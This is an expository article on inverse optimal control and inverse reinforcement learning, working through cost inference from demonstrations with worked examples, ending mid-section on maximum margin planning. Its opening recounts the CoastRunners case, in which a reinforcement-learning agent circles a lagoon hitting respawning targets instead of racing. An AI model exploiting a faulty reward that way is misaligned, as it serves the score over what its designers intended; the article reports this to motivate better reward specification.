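# Inverse optimal control: learning a cost from demonstrations instead of specifying a reward

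## Writing down a goal and showing it by example

Inverse optimal control is the problem of inferring, from recorded behaviour, the cost that the behaviour appears to minimise. A machine can then work out how to keep that cost low, without anyone having to write the goal down as a formula. Machine-learning researchers call the same problem inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They speak of rewards to maximise where control engineers speak of costs to minimise, and a reward is a cost with its sign reversed. Much of the interest in the problem comes from the trouble caused by writing goals as formulas, and the best-known case is a boat race.

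In 2016 the AI company OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the goal as finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to raise a numerical reward, and the reward was the game's score. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. The targets also reappear after a boat knocks them over. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each pass to their return. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20 per cent more than human players.

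The learning had worked, but the reward was faulty. Points came from targets, which never ran out, and circling collected them faster than racing did. DeepMind (2020) describes the points as a shaping reward, which is given along the way and meant to make the final goal easier to learn, but which can change which behaviour is best. A reward is misspecified when its optimal behaviour differs from what its designer wanted. OpenAI's researchers used the game's existing score as the reward and assumed that it would reflect the informal goal, as it more or less does for human players, who already want to finish the race.

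Rewarding progress along the course is a fairly obvious fix once someone has watched the boat go round in circles. Driving a car is a harder case, because the designer may know everything that matters and still be unable to write the reward. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) list what a driver on a highway trades off: a safe following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward function needs a number for each of these, so the designer has to decide, for example, how many metres of following distance one lane change is worth. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed they could state the weights with confidence. They added in a footnote that one might say in English that a driver maximises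 "personal happiness", but the problem is to express that as a function of quantities that a computer in the car can measure.

In practice, engineers adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks right. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, describe designers who had a computer program that turned any suitable performance index (their term for a cost) into the best control law for it. The designers worked by "cut-and-try", changing the index until the program produced something they judged good. The real criterion was then their own judgement, and the index was a means of satisfying it. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, still warn that reward design can be very challenging and that optimisation can exploit a reward in ways nobody wanted.

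### A robot arm carrying a cup

A smaller task is enough to define the terms. A robot arm with seven joints carries a cup of coffee across a table. A laptop sits on the table, and a person stands next to it. Researchers who study how robots learn from people have used versions of this scene for years.

The *state* describes the situation at one moment in enough detail to predict what can happen next. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a state of 19 numbers: three for the position of the gripper, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table. An *action* is the command sent to the joints at that moment. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state, or its probabilities, from the current state and action. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions, such as one complete carry across the table. A *policy*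 is a rule, possibly partly random, that chooses an action in each state. Control theorists call it a controller or control law.

None of this yet distinguishes a good carry from a bad one. That is the work of the *cost*, which assigns a number to each state (or to each state and action) and adds the numbers up along the trajectory. Designers usually build it from *features*, measurable quantities such as the tilt of the cup, the height of the gripper above the table, or its distance from the laptop and from the person. Write φ₁, φ₂ and so on for the features and w₁, w₂ and so on for their weights. The cost of a state s is then

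c(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s).

The weights determine how much of one feature is worth a given amount of another. In *Optimal Transport for Correctional Learning* (2023), a robot first estimates the weights of three such features from five demonstrated trajectories, then revises them when a person corrects its movement. Someone also has to choose which features to include in the sum. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) has eight candidates in its version of the scene, including the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. It prompts a language model with each candidate in turn, asking whether ignoring that feature would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome.

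Future costs may count for less than present ones. A cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a cost ten steps ahead counts for about 35 per cent of its undiscounted value. Discounting keeps the total finite when a task has no end. For a short task such as the cup, γ can be 1.

The last definition carries much of the later mathematics. The *feature expectations* of a policy π are the average total of each feature along the trajectories that the policy produces, with discounting if there is any:

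μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

where φ(s) is the list of all the features of state s, and E is the average over everything random in the policy, the dynamics and the starting state. Since the cost is a weighted sum, the weights can be taken outside the average, and the expected total cost of a policy is just w · μ(π): each feature expectation times its weight, added up. Two policies with the same feature expectations therefore cost the same, whatever the weights are. For a demonstrator, whose policy nobody can inspect, one estimates μ by averaging the feature totals of the recorded trajectories.

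For example, suppose the cup can travel by two routes and stays upright on both. The straight route takes 10 steps, 3 of them above the laptop. The detour takes 14 steps, none above the laptop. One feature counts steps and another counts steps above the laptop, both without discounting. The feature totals are then (10, 3) for the straight route and (14, 0) for the detour. A policy that chooses each route with equal probability has feature expectations of (12, 1.5).

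If each step costs 1 and each step above the laptop costs an extra w, the straight route costs 10 + 3w and the way round costs 14, so the two break even at w = 4/3. Setting w = 1 sounds cautious because it makes a step over the laptop cost twice as much as an ordinary step, but the robot will still carry coffee over the laptop. This is hard to see from the weight alone. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) includes a task in which the arm should keep clear of a laptop. A person who wants this can simply move the cup the long way round. If that person was minimising a cost of this form, w must be at least 4/3.

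### Writing, copying, inferring

The designer can give the arm its goal in three ways. The first is to write the cost and have an optimiser minimise it, as with the boat, where the score served as the reward. The second is to record a person doing the task and have the machine copy the person's actions. The third is to have the machine infer a cost from the recordings and then optimise that cost.

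In *behavioural cloning*, the plainest form of copying, the machine learns to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, much as other programs learn to predict a label from a photograph. It needs no cost function and no knowledge of the dynamics. It was also the first remedy OpenAI suggested for the boat. The remedy looks sound for that failure, because nearly all human players try to complete the course and an agent that imitated them would try too. It would presumably have finished the race with a lower score. Replaying a recorded trajectory, the crudest sort of copying, fails as soon as the surroundings change. Abbeel and Ng point out that it would be useless on a highway, where the traffic is different every time. A cloned policy does respond to the state, but small errors can take it into states that the demonstrator never visited, where it has nothing to copy.

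A machine that infers a cost treats the same recordings as evidence of what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. Once it infers that the space above the laptop has a high cost, it can plan a new route when someone moves the laptop. This approach requires stronger assumptions. The machine needs the dynamics or a simulator, features or a way to learn them, and a hypothesis about how the demonstrator's behaviour relates to the cost, since people are not perfect optimisers.

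The method can work at a very large scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call work on Google Maps the largest published application they know of. Researchers inferred from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery against one another. Planning routes with the inferred reward improved global route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Abbeel and Ng could not write down trade-offs of this kind, though theirs concerned how to handle the car rather than which road to take.

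Optimising a known cost is the *forward problem*, and inferring the cost is the *inverse problem*. They exchange an input for an output:

| | Forward problem | Inverse problem |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The dynamics and a cost | The dynamics and demonstrated trajectories, or the demonstrator's whole policy |
| Output | A policy with the lowest expected total cost | A cost under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so |
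| With the cup | Given w = 2, take the way round | Given the way round, conclude that w is at least 4/3 |

The last row shows that the forward problem has one definite answer, while the inverse problem has many. Every weight from 4/3 upwards explains the demonstration equally well, and so does a cost of zero everywhere, under which no behaviour is better than any other. The inverse problem also usually takes more work. A common procedure is to guess a cost, solve the forward problem for it, compare the result with the demonstrations, adjust the guess and repeat, so solving one inverse problem requires solving many forward ones.

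The inverse question came from control theory. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked which costs, if any, make a given control law optimal, and answered the question for a restricted class of linear systems. He hoped to learn what all optimal control laws have in common. A year later Obermayer and Muckler asked what criterion a person steering a machine is optimizing, if the person is performing optimally, but their data were inconclusive. Russell (1998) proposed the problem to machine-learning researchers in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave the first algorithms under that name, two for a fully known policy and one for a finite set of recorded trajectories. Economists had been inferring people's preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s, using much the same mathematics.

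### The case for inferring a cost

The usual reason for inferring a cost, even if copying is simpler and assumes less, is a claim about what a task is. Abbeel and Ng wrote that reinforcement learning as a field rests on the presupposition that the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They offered no proof, and succinctness, robustness and transferability are separate claims, any of which could be false while the others hold.

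Succinctness looks like the safest argument for learning a cost rather than a policy, but it depends on how each is represented. With features for tilt, height, laptop and person, the arm's cost needs only four weights. A policy has to give an action for every state, and if each of the 19 numbers in the state could take only ten values, a complete table would have 10¹⁹ rows (fewer, since the nine orientation numbers constrain one another). Abbeel and Ng also cite work in biomechanics in which one simple criterion, that movements be as smooth as possible, explains complicated limb movements in primates. But four weights are enough for the arm because somebody has already found the right four features, and a policy need not be a table. When the machine must learn the features as well, the reward can become large. The network in *Masked IRL* has more than 65,000 weights between its hidden layers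 alone, and the Google Maps reward has 360 million parameters.

A definition is robust if it still gives guidance when something goes wrong. If a person bumps the arm off its route, the cost still ranks every way of continuing, including those no one demonstrated. That ranking may be wrong if the inferred weights are wrong for situations the demonstrations didn't cover.

The main practical hope for an inferred reward is that it will still predict behaviour when conditions change, and economists rely on this too. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour alone could not show what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred car buyers' preferences under the high tax and then computed what the same buyers would do under other rates. It predicted that combining a lower tax on new cars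 with a higher tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off, raise revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions. This prediction depends on how accurate the inferred preferences are, and Rawat and Rust stress that two rewards can explain the same behaviour perfectly and still imply different behaviour once the dynamics change.

Abbeel and Ng's own method does not test the premise. It searches for a policy whose feature expectations μ(π) are close to the demonstrator's. Because a policy's value is w · μ(π), such a policy performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under the true weights w, whatever they are. The method can therefore succeed without finding those weights.

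## Recovering a cost from optimal behaviour

The inverse problem is easiest when the whole control law is available and is known to be optimal for some cost. With no recording errors or human lapses, any remaining doubt about the cost comes from the problem itself. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, posed the question in this form a year before Kalman. They asked which criterion functions lead to a given optimal policy under the equations that constrain the system, and found methods of solution for some simple cases.

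### A control law known in full

Let x be how far a machine has drifted from its target, and suppose that dx/dt = x + u, where u is the control. Without control, the drift grows exponentially. An engineer applies u = −kx, which pushes against the drift in proportion to its size, where k is the *gain*. Then dx/dt = (1 − k)x, and any gain above 1 brings x back to zero. Suppose the cost is the integral over time of qx² + ru², where q is the weight on drift and r is the weight on effort. For a linear system with a quadratic cost, the best control law is linear in the state, so we only need to find the gain that minimises the cost.

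From a starting drift x₀, the state decays as x₀ times e to the power −(k − 1)t. Integrating its square gives x₀²/(2(k − 1)) for the accumulated drift, and the accumulated effort is k² times as much. The total cost is therefore

J(k) = x₀² (q + rk²) / (2(k − 1)).

Setting the derivative with respect to k to zero gives rk² − 2rk − q = 0, or

q/r = k² − 2k.

In the inverse problem k is known, so we can calculate the ratio q/r directly. For example, a gain of 3 gives q/r = 9 − 6 = 3. We can recover only the ratio, because multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the optimal controller. Setting q = 3 and r = 1 gives the same controller as q = 300 and r = 100.

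A gain of 1.5 also stabilises the machine, but the formula gives q/r = 2.25 − 3 = −0.75. A negative q would reward the controller for being away from its target, so no cost of this kind with q at least 0 makes the gain optimal. With x₀ = 1, a gain of 1.5 accumulates a drift of 1 and an effort of 2.25. A gain of 3 uses the same effort, since it pushes harder but for a shorter time, and accumulates a drift of only 0.25. A gain of 2 accumulates less of both than a gain of 1.5, with a drift of 0.5 and an effort of 2, so its total cost is lower for any q of at least 0 and any positive r.

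Kalman's 1964 paper, *When Is a Linear System Optimal?*, gave a general test for linear systems with one control. Imagine cutting the feedback loop where the control enters the machine, feeding in a sine wave of frequency ω, and subtracting what comes back round the loop from what went in. Engineers call the result the *return difference*. For a system dx/dt = Ax + bu with control law u = −kx, where x is now a list of numbers, A a matrix, and b and k lists, it is

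1 + k(iωI − A)⁻¹b,

a complex number for each frequency. Kalman proved, under mild conditions on the system, that a stabilising control law is optimal for some cost made of a non-negative quadratic in the state plus the square of the control if and only if the size of this number is at least 1 at every frequency. In the one-dimensional example the return difference is 1 + k/(iω − 1), and its squared size is

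1 + (k² − 2k)/(ω² + 1).

The numerator k² − 2k is again the ratio q/r, so a stabilising gain passes the test exactly when k is at least 2. With k = 1.5, the size of the return difference falls to 0.5 at zero frequency. A value below 1 means that feedback magnifies disturbances at that frequency, which engineers had reasons to dislike long before anyone asked about optimality. The theorem tied optimality, which seems to depend on the designer's preferences, to a property engineers can measure on the hardware.

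The answer depends on which costs are allowed. If the cost may contain products of state and control, a gain of 1.5 is optimal for (u + 1.5x)², because that controller keeps the cost at zero. Any control law is optimal for a cost that penalises only deviations from it. Expanding the square gives u² + 3xu + 2.25x². Because u = dx/dt − x, the product xu equals x·dx/dt − x², and the integral of x·dx/dt is −x₀²/2 for every controller that brings x to zero. Replacing 3xu with −3x² therefore doesn't change how the cost ranks such controllers. The result is u² − 0.75x², which has the same negative ratio of state weight to control weight as before.

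The two costs look different but lead to the same controller. Casti (1980), in *On the general inverse problem of optimal control theory*, derived necessary and sufficient conditions for two integral criteria to yield the same optimal feedback law under fixed dynamics. This can happen, for example, when the criteria differ by a term such as x·dx/dt, whose integral depends only on where the trajectory starts and ends (machine-learning researchers call the counterpart potential shaping). With more state variables there are more such terms. For a cart with position y, the product of y and the cart's velocity is one of them, so the cart's controller does not determine the weight of that product, even with r fixed.

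### Finitely many states

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* poses the same question for a system with finitely many states and actions. Ng and Russell worked with rewards, so the signs are reversed here. Number the actions so that the demonstrator takes action 1 in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of each next state after action 1, and Pₐ the same for another action a. Let R be the list of unknown rewards, one for each state, and V the list of values, where the value of a state is the expected discounted reward from there onwards under the demonstrator's policy. A state's value is its own reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next:

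V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R.

The rest follows from Bellman's optimality condition, which is where Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, starts the proof. A policy is optimal if and only if no single change of action in any state would raise the value. The reward of the present state is the same whichever action follows, so it cancels, and the comparison involves only the next states: P₁V must be at least PₐV in every row. Substituting for V gives

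(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

If the dynamics and the policy are known, the coefficients of R are known too. The condition is therefore a set of linear inequalities in the rewards, one for each state and each action not taken. Its solutions are all the rewards that make the policy optimal. R = 0 is always a solution, since both sides are then zero. So is any constant reward, because the transition probabilities in each row sum to 1 for every action.

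A simplified version of the scene with the cup has two states, clear of the laptop and above it, and two actions, one leading to each state. A demonstrator who always moves the cup to the clear state, or keeps it there, satisfies the inequalities if and only if the reward for being clear is at least the reward for being above the laptop. The demonstration reveals nothing else about the reward. If the demonstrator instead moves the cup back and forth forever, each move must be at least as good as staying put, so the two states must have equal values and therefore equal rewards. Only a constant reward explains this behaviour, and a constant reward explains any other behaviour just as well. As with the gain of 1.5, the permitted class of rewards contains no informative explanation of the policy.

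To pick a single reward, Ng and Russell added what they called natural heuristics. For each state, they take the gap between the value of the demonstrated action and that of the best alternative. They then choose the rewards that maximise the sum of these gaps minus λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, subject to the inequalities and a fixed bound on the size of each reward. Maximising the gaps favours rewards under which the demonstrator's choices clearly matter, which works against the zero reward. The bound prevents the gaps from being enlarged by scaling up all the rewards. The λ penalty favours simplicity, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that it encourages rewards that are zero in all but a few states. The problem is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

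For the cup, with a bound of 1, the program returns a reward of +1 for being clear and −1 for being above the laptop if λ is below 2. If λ is above 2, the penalty outweighs the gaps and the program returns the zero reward. The demonstration fits rewards of 0 and −1 just as well, so the values +1 and −1 come from the bound and the objective.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the program so that it can't return zero. They require every gap to be at least 1 and minimise the sum of the absolute rewards. For the cup, this leaves a tie between (1, 0), (0, −1) and every point between them. Their version has a guarantee for the common case in which the transition probabilities are estimated. Let β be the largest number for which some reward with absolute values summing to 1 makes every gap at least β. If the estimated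 coefficients of the inequalities are off by no more than β/2, the recovered reward still makes the demonstrator's policy optimal under the true probabilities. The number of samples needed grows as 1/β², and when β is close to zero, a tiny estimation error can change which rewards fit.

In *Reward Compatibility*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) replace the yes-or-no inequalities with a degree of fit. The closer the demonstrator's performance under a reward is to the best possible, the more compatible that reward is with the demonstrations. This allows for a demonstrator who is only nearly optimal, though a reward of zero still fits perfectly.

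### Turning a trajectory into equations

Usually only a recording of what the demonstrator did is available, not the control law. If the recorded trajectory is optimal, a small change to any one control leaves the total cost unchanged to first order, because otherwise a small change in one direction or the other would have lowered it. This condition, called *stationarity*, holds at each time step, so even a short trajectory supplies several equations.

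Suppose the next state is the present state plus the control. The system starts at x₀ = 10, and someone records the controls u₀ = −6 and u₁ = −2, so the states that follow are x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 2. The cost is

w(x₁² + x₂²) + v(u₀² + u₁²),

with w and v unknown. Changing u₀ by a small amount shifts both later states by the same amount, and changing u₁ shifts only x₂. Setting the two derivatives to zero and dividing by 2 gives

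w(x₁ + x₂) + vu₀ = 6w − 6v = 0,

wx₂ + vu₁ = 2w − 2v = 0.

Both equations give v = w, so the demonstrator weighs effort and distance from zero equally. As with the gain, the scale is lost.

For longer or nonlinear problems it would be awkward to trace how each control affects every later state. Pontryagin's principle keeps track of this with one extra quantity per state variable and time step, the *costate*, which is the amount by which the remaining cost would rise if that state rose by one unit. In the example,

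p₂ = 2wx₂ and p₁ = 2wx₁ + p₂,

2vu₀ + p₁ = 0 and 2vu₁ + p₂ = 0.

The first line is solved backwards from the end of the trajectory, and the second balances each control's immediate cost against its effect on later costs. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the general conditions for a constrained optimum, give the same equations when the dynamics are the constraints.

In the forward problem, these equations are solved for the states and controls, and they can be badly nonlinear. In the inverse problem, the states and controls are already recorded, so every derivative of the dynamics and of the features is a known number. Only the weights and the costates are unknown, and both enter linearly, even when the dynamics are nonlinear, provided that the cost is a weighted sum of known features. Linear regression therefore replaces a search over costs, and there is no forward problem to solve.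 According to *Inverse Optimal Control from Incomplete Trajectory Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018), Keshavarz and colleagues used the KKT conditions in this way in 2011, and Johnson and colleagues used Pontryagin's principle in 2013.

With imperfect data the equations no longer agree. Suppose the recorded controls are −5.5 and −2.2, so that the states work out as 4.5 and 2.3. The equations become 6.8w = 5.5v and 2.3w = 2.2v, which imply v/w = 1.24 and v/w = 1.05. A *residual method* chooses the weights that violate the conditions least, usually in the sense of least squares. Someone must first fix the scale, say by setting w = 1, because otherwise zero weights satisfy everything once again. The answer is then

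v/w = (6.8 × 5.5 + 2.3 × 2.2) / (5.5² + 2.2²) ≈ 1.21.

Errors of 8 and 10 per cent in the controls produced an error of 21 per cent in the ratio. Ordinary regression assumes noise only in the predicted quantity, but here noise also affects the coefficients. Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger note in *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) that the least-squares estimate is therefore biased in general, although it has worked well in practice when the noise is small.

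Some perfect recordings also contain no information about the weights. If the system starts at zero and the demonstrator correctly does nothing, both equations reduce to 0 = 0, so any weights satisfy them.

### When part of the trajectory is missing

Working backwards from the end of a trajectory requires having observed the end, but a camera may lose sight of the demonstrator, or a robot may need to infer someone's aim before the movement is over. Jin and colleagues therefore treat the costate just after the last observed step as another unknown, which represents all of the unseen future's influence on the observed decisions.

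Take the two recorded steps again, with controls −6 and −2, but suppose that nobody knows whether the movement continued. Let p₃ be the unknown costate after x₂. The equations are now

12w − 12v + p₃ = 0,

4w − 4v + p₃ = 0.

The *recovery matrix* is the table of coefficients, here with rows (12, −12, 1) and (4, −4, 1). Subtracting one equation from the other gives v = w, and then p₃ = 0. A value of p₃ = 0 means that no later cost influenced the choices, which is correct because the cost ended at x₂. The first step alone would give one equation in three unknowns, and any ratio of v to w could satisfy it.

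In general the matrix has a row for each control at each observed step, a column for each candidate feature and a column for each state variable. The rank of the matrix is the number of linearly independent rows. The weights are determined up to scale once the rank is one less than the number of columns. Further observations can't lower the rank, so Jin and colleagues' algorithm adds time steps one at a time and stops when the rank is high enough. It doesn't require the movement's start time, its duration or information about whether its end point is fixed. The candidate features must include all the relevant ones but may also include irrelevant ones. Jin and colleagues tested the method on a linear system with a quadratic cost and on a simulated robot arm.

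The extra unknown can make the estimate less accurate when the data are noisy. With the controls −5.5 and −2.2, the rows become (13.6, −11, 1) and (4.6, −4.4, 1). The solution is v/w = 1.36, with p₃ = 1.4 when w = 1. Both equations now hold exactly, but the ratio is further from the true value than the least-squares estimate of 1.21, because p₃, which represents the unknown future, has fitted part of the noise.

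### Solving the forward problem inside the fit

A residual method fits weights without computing the behaviour they would produce. The alternative is to guess a cost, solve the forward problem, adjust the guess and repeat. This is called *bilevel* fitting because one optimisation runs inside another. Ng and Russell's algorithm for recorded trajectories already worked this way. As The Gradient describes it, the algorithm keeps a list of policies. At each step, it chooses the feature weights under which the demonstrator outperforms the listed policies by as much as possible, finds the optimal policy for those weights and adds it to the list.

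For the noisy two-step recording, the bilevel fit chooses the ratio whose optimal controls lie closest to the recorded −5.5 and −2.2. That ratio is about 1.26, and its optimal controls are −5.52 and −1.98. The residual method gave 1.21, which is slightly closer to the true ratio of 1, but one recording is not enough to choose between the methods. The residual method minimises the violation of the optimality conditions, while the bilevel fit minimises the distance between the recorded trajectory and the optimal one.

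The usual objection to bilevel fitting is the computing cost. Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Sparse Demonstrations*, point out that some earlier methods worked without derivatives and had to solve several optimal control problems for a single update of the cost. Newer methods calculate how the optimal trajectory changes with the weights. The idea is easiest to see for one variable. If x* minimises c(x, θ), where θ is the parameter to be learned, then the slope of c is zero at x*, and it must stay zero as θ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

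dx*/dθ = −c_xθ / c_xx,

where c_xx is the curvature of c in x and c_xθ is the rate at which its slope changes with θ. The calculation uses only the solution, so the computer doesn't have to store or retrace the steps by which the solver found it.

*A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this to whole trajectories. Differential dynamic programming solves a forward problem by repeating a backward and a forward sweep. The backward sweep approximates the cost around the current trajectory with a quadratic and computes how each control should respond to the state. The forward sweep applies those responses to get a better trajectory. Cao and colleagues add θ to the state as a component that never changes. One more pair of sweeps over this enlarged system then gives the derivatives of the whole trajectory with respect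 to θ, in time proportional to the trajectory's length. The same calculation can fit unknown parameters of the dynamics and constraints along with those of the cost.

Cao and colleagues' main objection to earlier work is that its outer optimisation matches trajectories, which treats each deviation from the optimum as a separate recording error. When a demonstrator reacts to disturbances, the deviations depend on one another, because a gust of wind at one moment changes every later control. They illustrate this with a variant of the two-step problem in which the weights on both controls and on x₂ are 1 and only the weight θ on x₁ is unknown. If θ = 1, the optimal path from 10 is again 4 and then 2. Suppose that after the first control of −6 a gust pushes the system to 5 instead of 4. The demonstrator responds with −2.5 and ends at 2.5. Every decision was optimal when it was made, yet the θ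 that best matches the recorded states and controls is about 0.67. The stationarity equations give θ = 0.7, which is little better, because they treat the first control as if the demonstrator had foreseen the gust.

Cao and colleagues solve this by comparing feedback policies. For each candidate cost, they compute the optimal trajectory and the optimal correction for small departures from it, then compare each recorded control with the one this policy would choose in the recorded state. In the gust example, the policy for θ = 1 prescribes the first control when the state is 10 and the second when it is 5, so the fit recovers θ = 1.

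Cao and colleagues tested this closed-loop fit in simulations of a pole on a cart, a robot arm, a quadrotor and a rocket, with demonstrations generated by a feedback controller. Matching trajectories under constraints reduced the trajectory mismatch, but the parameter error grew for the cart, the quadrotor and the rocket. The closed-loop fits reduced both. The learned controllers were then run from a new starting point with added disturbances, 100 times at each noise level, and the closed-loop versions stayed at least ten times closer to the true optimal trajectories. Each gradient took 5 to 25 times as long to compute, but the fits converged within seconds. The comparison somewhat favours the closed-loop method, because the simulated demonstrators corrected their course in just the way it assumes and because its fits used a faster optimiser than the trajectory matching did.

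Even this fit can look perfect when its parameters are wrong. With two sampled instants from each demonstration, the closed-loop mismatch fell rapidly but the parameter error stayed well above zero, because other parameters fit those two instants equally well. Each instant contributes one equation per control, and the simulated quadrotor had nine unknown parameters. Judging by the numbers Cao and colleagues report, it needed three instants before the parameter error dropped.

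Cao and colleagues also flew a real quadrotor through two gates. The cost drew it towards the centre of each gate in turn, and two weights that added up to 1 set how strongly. From the same demonstration, trajectory matching gave weights of 0.74 and 0.26, and the closed-loop fit gave 0.45 and 0.55. The true weights are unknown, so they tested whether the quadrotor completed the course in new conditions. They tried a longer planning horizon, a new start, a new goal, a moved second gate and an airframe with 387 grams of parts removed, flying each case five times. The quadrotor passed both gates in all of these settings with the closed-loop weights, but missed the second gate with the trajectory-matching weights. When they moved that gate even further, it failed with the closed-loop weights too.

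### Limits that the demonstrator ran into

The equations so far assume that the demonstrator could have changed every control in either direction. But motors have maximum forces and roads have edges, and a demonstrator at such a limit may stay there only because going further is impossible. Control engineers write a limit as an inequality constraint and call it *active* when the trajectory touches it.

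Return to the two-step problem with v = w, and suppose that no control can be stronger than 5. The demonstrator would have liked to start with −6 but can apply only −5. The best continuation is then −2.5, and the states are 5 and 2.5. Someone who overlooks the limit writes down the same stationarity equations as before:

7.5w − 5v = 0,

2.5w − 2.5v = 0.

The first gives v/w = 1.5, the second gives 1, and least squares gives 1.4. The first control was weak because of the motor's limit, but it looks like a reluctance to spend effort. More demonstrations from the same start won't help, because they all have the same distortion. A machine using this cost would be too cautious wherever the limit didn't constrain it.

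If the limit is known, the KKT conditions handle it by adding another unknown, a *multiplier*, which measures how hard the demonstrator presses against the limit. The multiplier can't be negative, and it must be zero wherever the constraint is inactive. The first equation becomes 7.5w − 5v − η = 0, where η is the multiplier divided by 2. Nothing but this equation determines η, so the second equation alone decides the weights, and it gives v = w with η = 2.5w. An active limit uses up an equation that would otherwise have informed the weights. If the demonstrator had been at the limit in both steps, the recording would have revealed only an upper bound on v/w. (Inferring limits that nobody knows in advance is a separate problem.)

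Noise undoes this correction. If the sensor records the first control as −4.9, the constraint looks inactive, the rule sets the multiplier to zero, and the biased equation returns. Rickenbach and colleagues observe that random noise has zero probability of landing exactly on a limit, so with noisy data the standard method ignores every constraint. One patch is to treat a recorded violation, such as −5.1, as if it lay exactly on the limit, but this doesn't help with recordings that fall just inside.

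Rickenbach and colleagues instead replace the constraint with a penalty in the cost. The penalty is zero within the limit and grows in proportion to any violation, and they estimate its size along with the weights. For noise-free demonstrations, they proved that the estimated weights are the same as with the original constraint. For noisy ones, they average the penalty over the assumed bell-shaped distribution of the noise, which rounds off the corner where the penalty starts to grow. A control recorded near the limit then counts as partly constrained, and the noise level determines the amount of rounding. The method requires linear constraints, a known noise level, and a hand-picked threshold below which the rounded penalty counts as zero.

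Rickenbach and colleagues ran simulations with a mass on a spring, an inverted pendulum and a simple model of a steered vehicle, each with one limit on a control. Each fit used ten noisy demonstrations of ten steps each, and they repeated each experiment ten times. The table gives the average error in the recovered weights, whose true values lie between 3 and 10. The noise is expressed as a percentage of the average control.

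| Simulated system | Noise | Standard KKT fit | Violations moved to the limit | Rounded penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass on a spring | 5% | 4.34 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Mass on a spring | 10% | 4.12 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5% | 8.60 | 8.50 | 0.86 |
| Inverted pendulum | 10% | 8.60 | 8.59 | 1.70 |
| Steered vehicle | 5% | 372.84 | 3.19 | 0.25 |
| Steered vehicle | 10% | 434.81 | 66.70 | 0.64 |

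With almost no noise, all three methods recovered the weights nearly perfectly. With 5 per cent noise, the standard fit was already useless. Its error on the pendulum was 8.60, the same as if it had got the first weight right and set the other two, whose true values are 5 and 7, to zero. The simple patch did slightly better than the more complex rounded penalty for the mass on a spring, but it failed on the pendulum and was erratic on the vehicle.

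Rickenbach and colleagues also gave the fit a wrong vehicle length, drawn at random from within 5 per cent of the true value. Even with almost noise-free recordings, the average error rose from zero to 2.74 for the standard fit and to 0.45 for the fit with the rounded penalty. All of these methods take the dynamics as given, and the regression compensates for a mistake in the dynamics by changing the weights.

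## Recovering a cost from imperfect demonstrations

The residual and bilevel fits tolerate small errors in the recorded controls, but people also make larger mistakes. Suppose the cup can cross the table by a wide, a middle or a direct route, which keep it near the laptop for 1, 2 and 4 seconds respectively. This time is the only feature, and the cost of a route is w times the number of seconds. In ten carries, a person takes the wide route eight times and the middle route twice. If every carry has to be optimal, the two routes must have the same cost, which requires w = 0. The two mistakes therefore remove any penalty for being near the laptop, even though the other eight carries suggest there is one, and two mistakes in a thousand carries would do the same.

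Some apparent mistakes in demonstrations are sensible decisions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the planning model may capture only part of what matters to the demonstrator. For example, a driver's detour around a street closed for repairs looks like a mistake if the model's map does not show the repairs.

### Margins and probabilities over costs

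One early remedy was to allow suboptimal demonstrations but penalise them. In maximum margin planning, which Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich published in 2006, each demonstration should cost less than every alternative by a margin that grows with the alternative's difference from the demonstration. In Oh's presentation of the problem, a *slack* variable makes up any shortfall in this margin, and the program minimises the slack together with the size of the weights.

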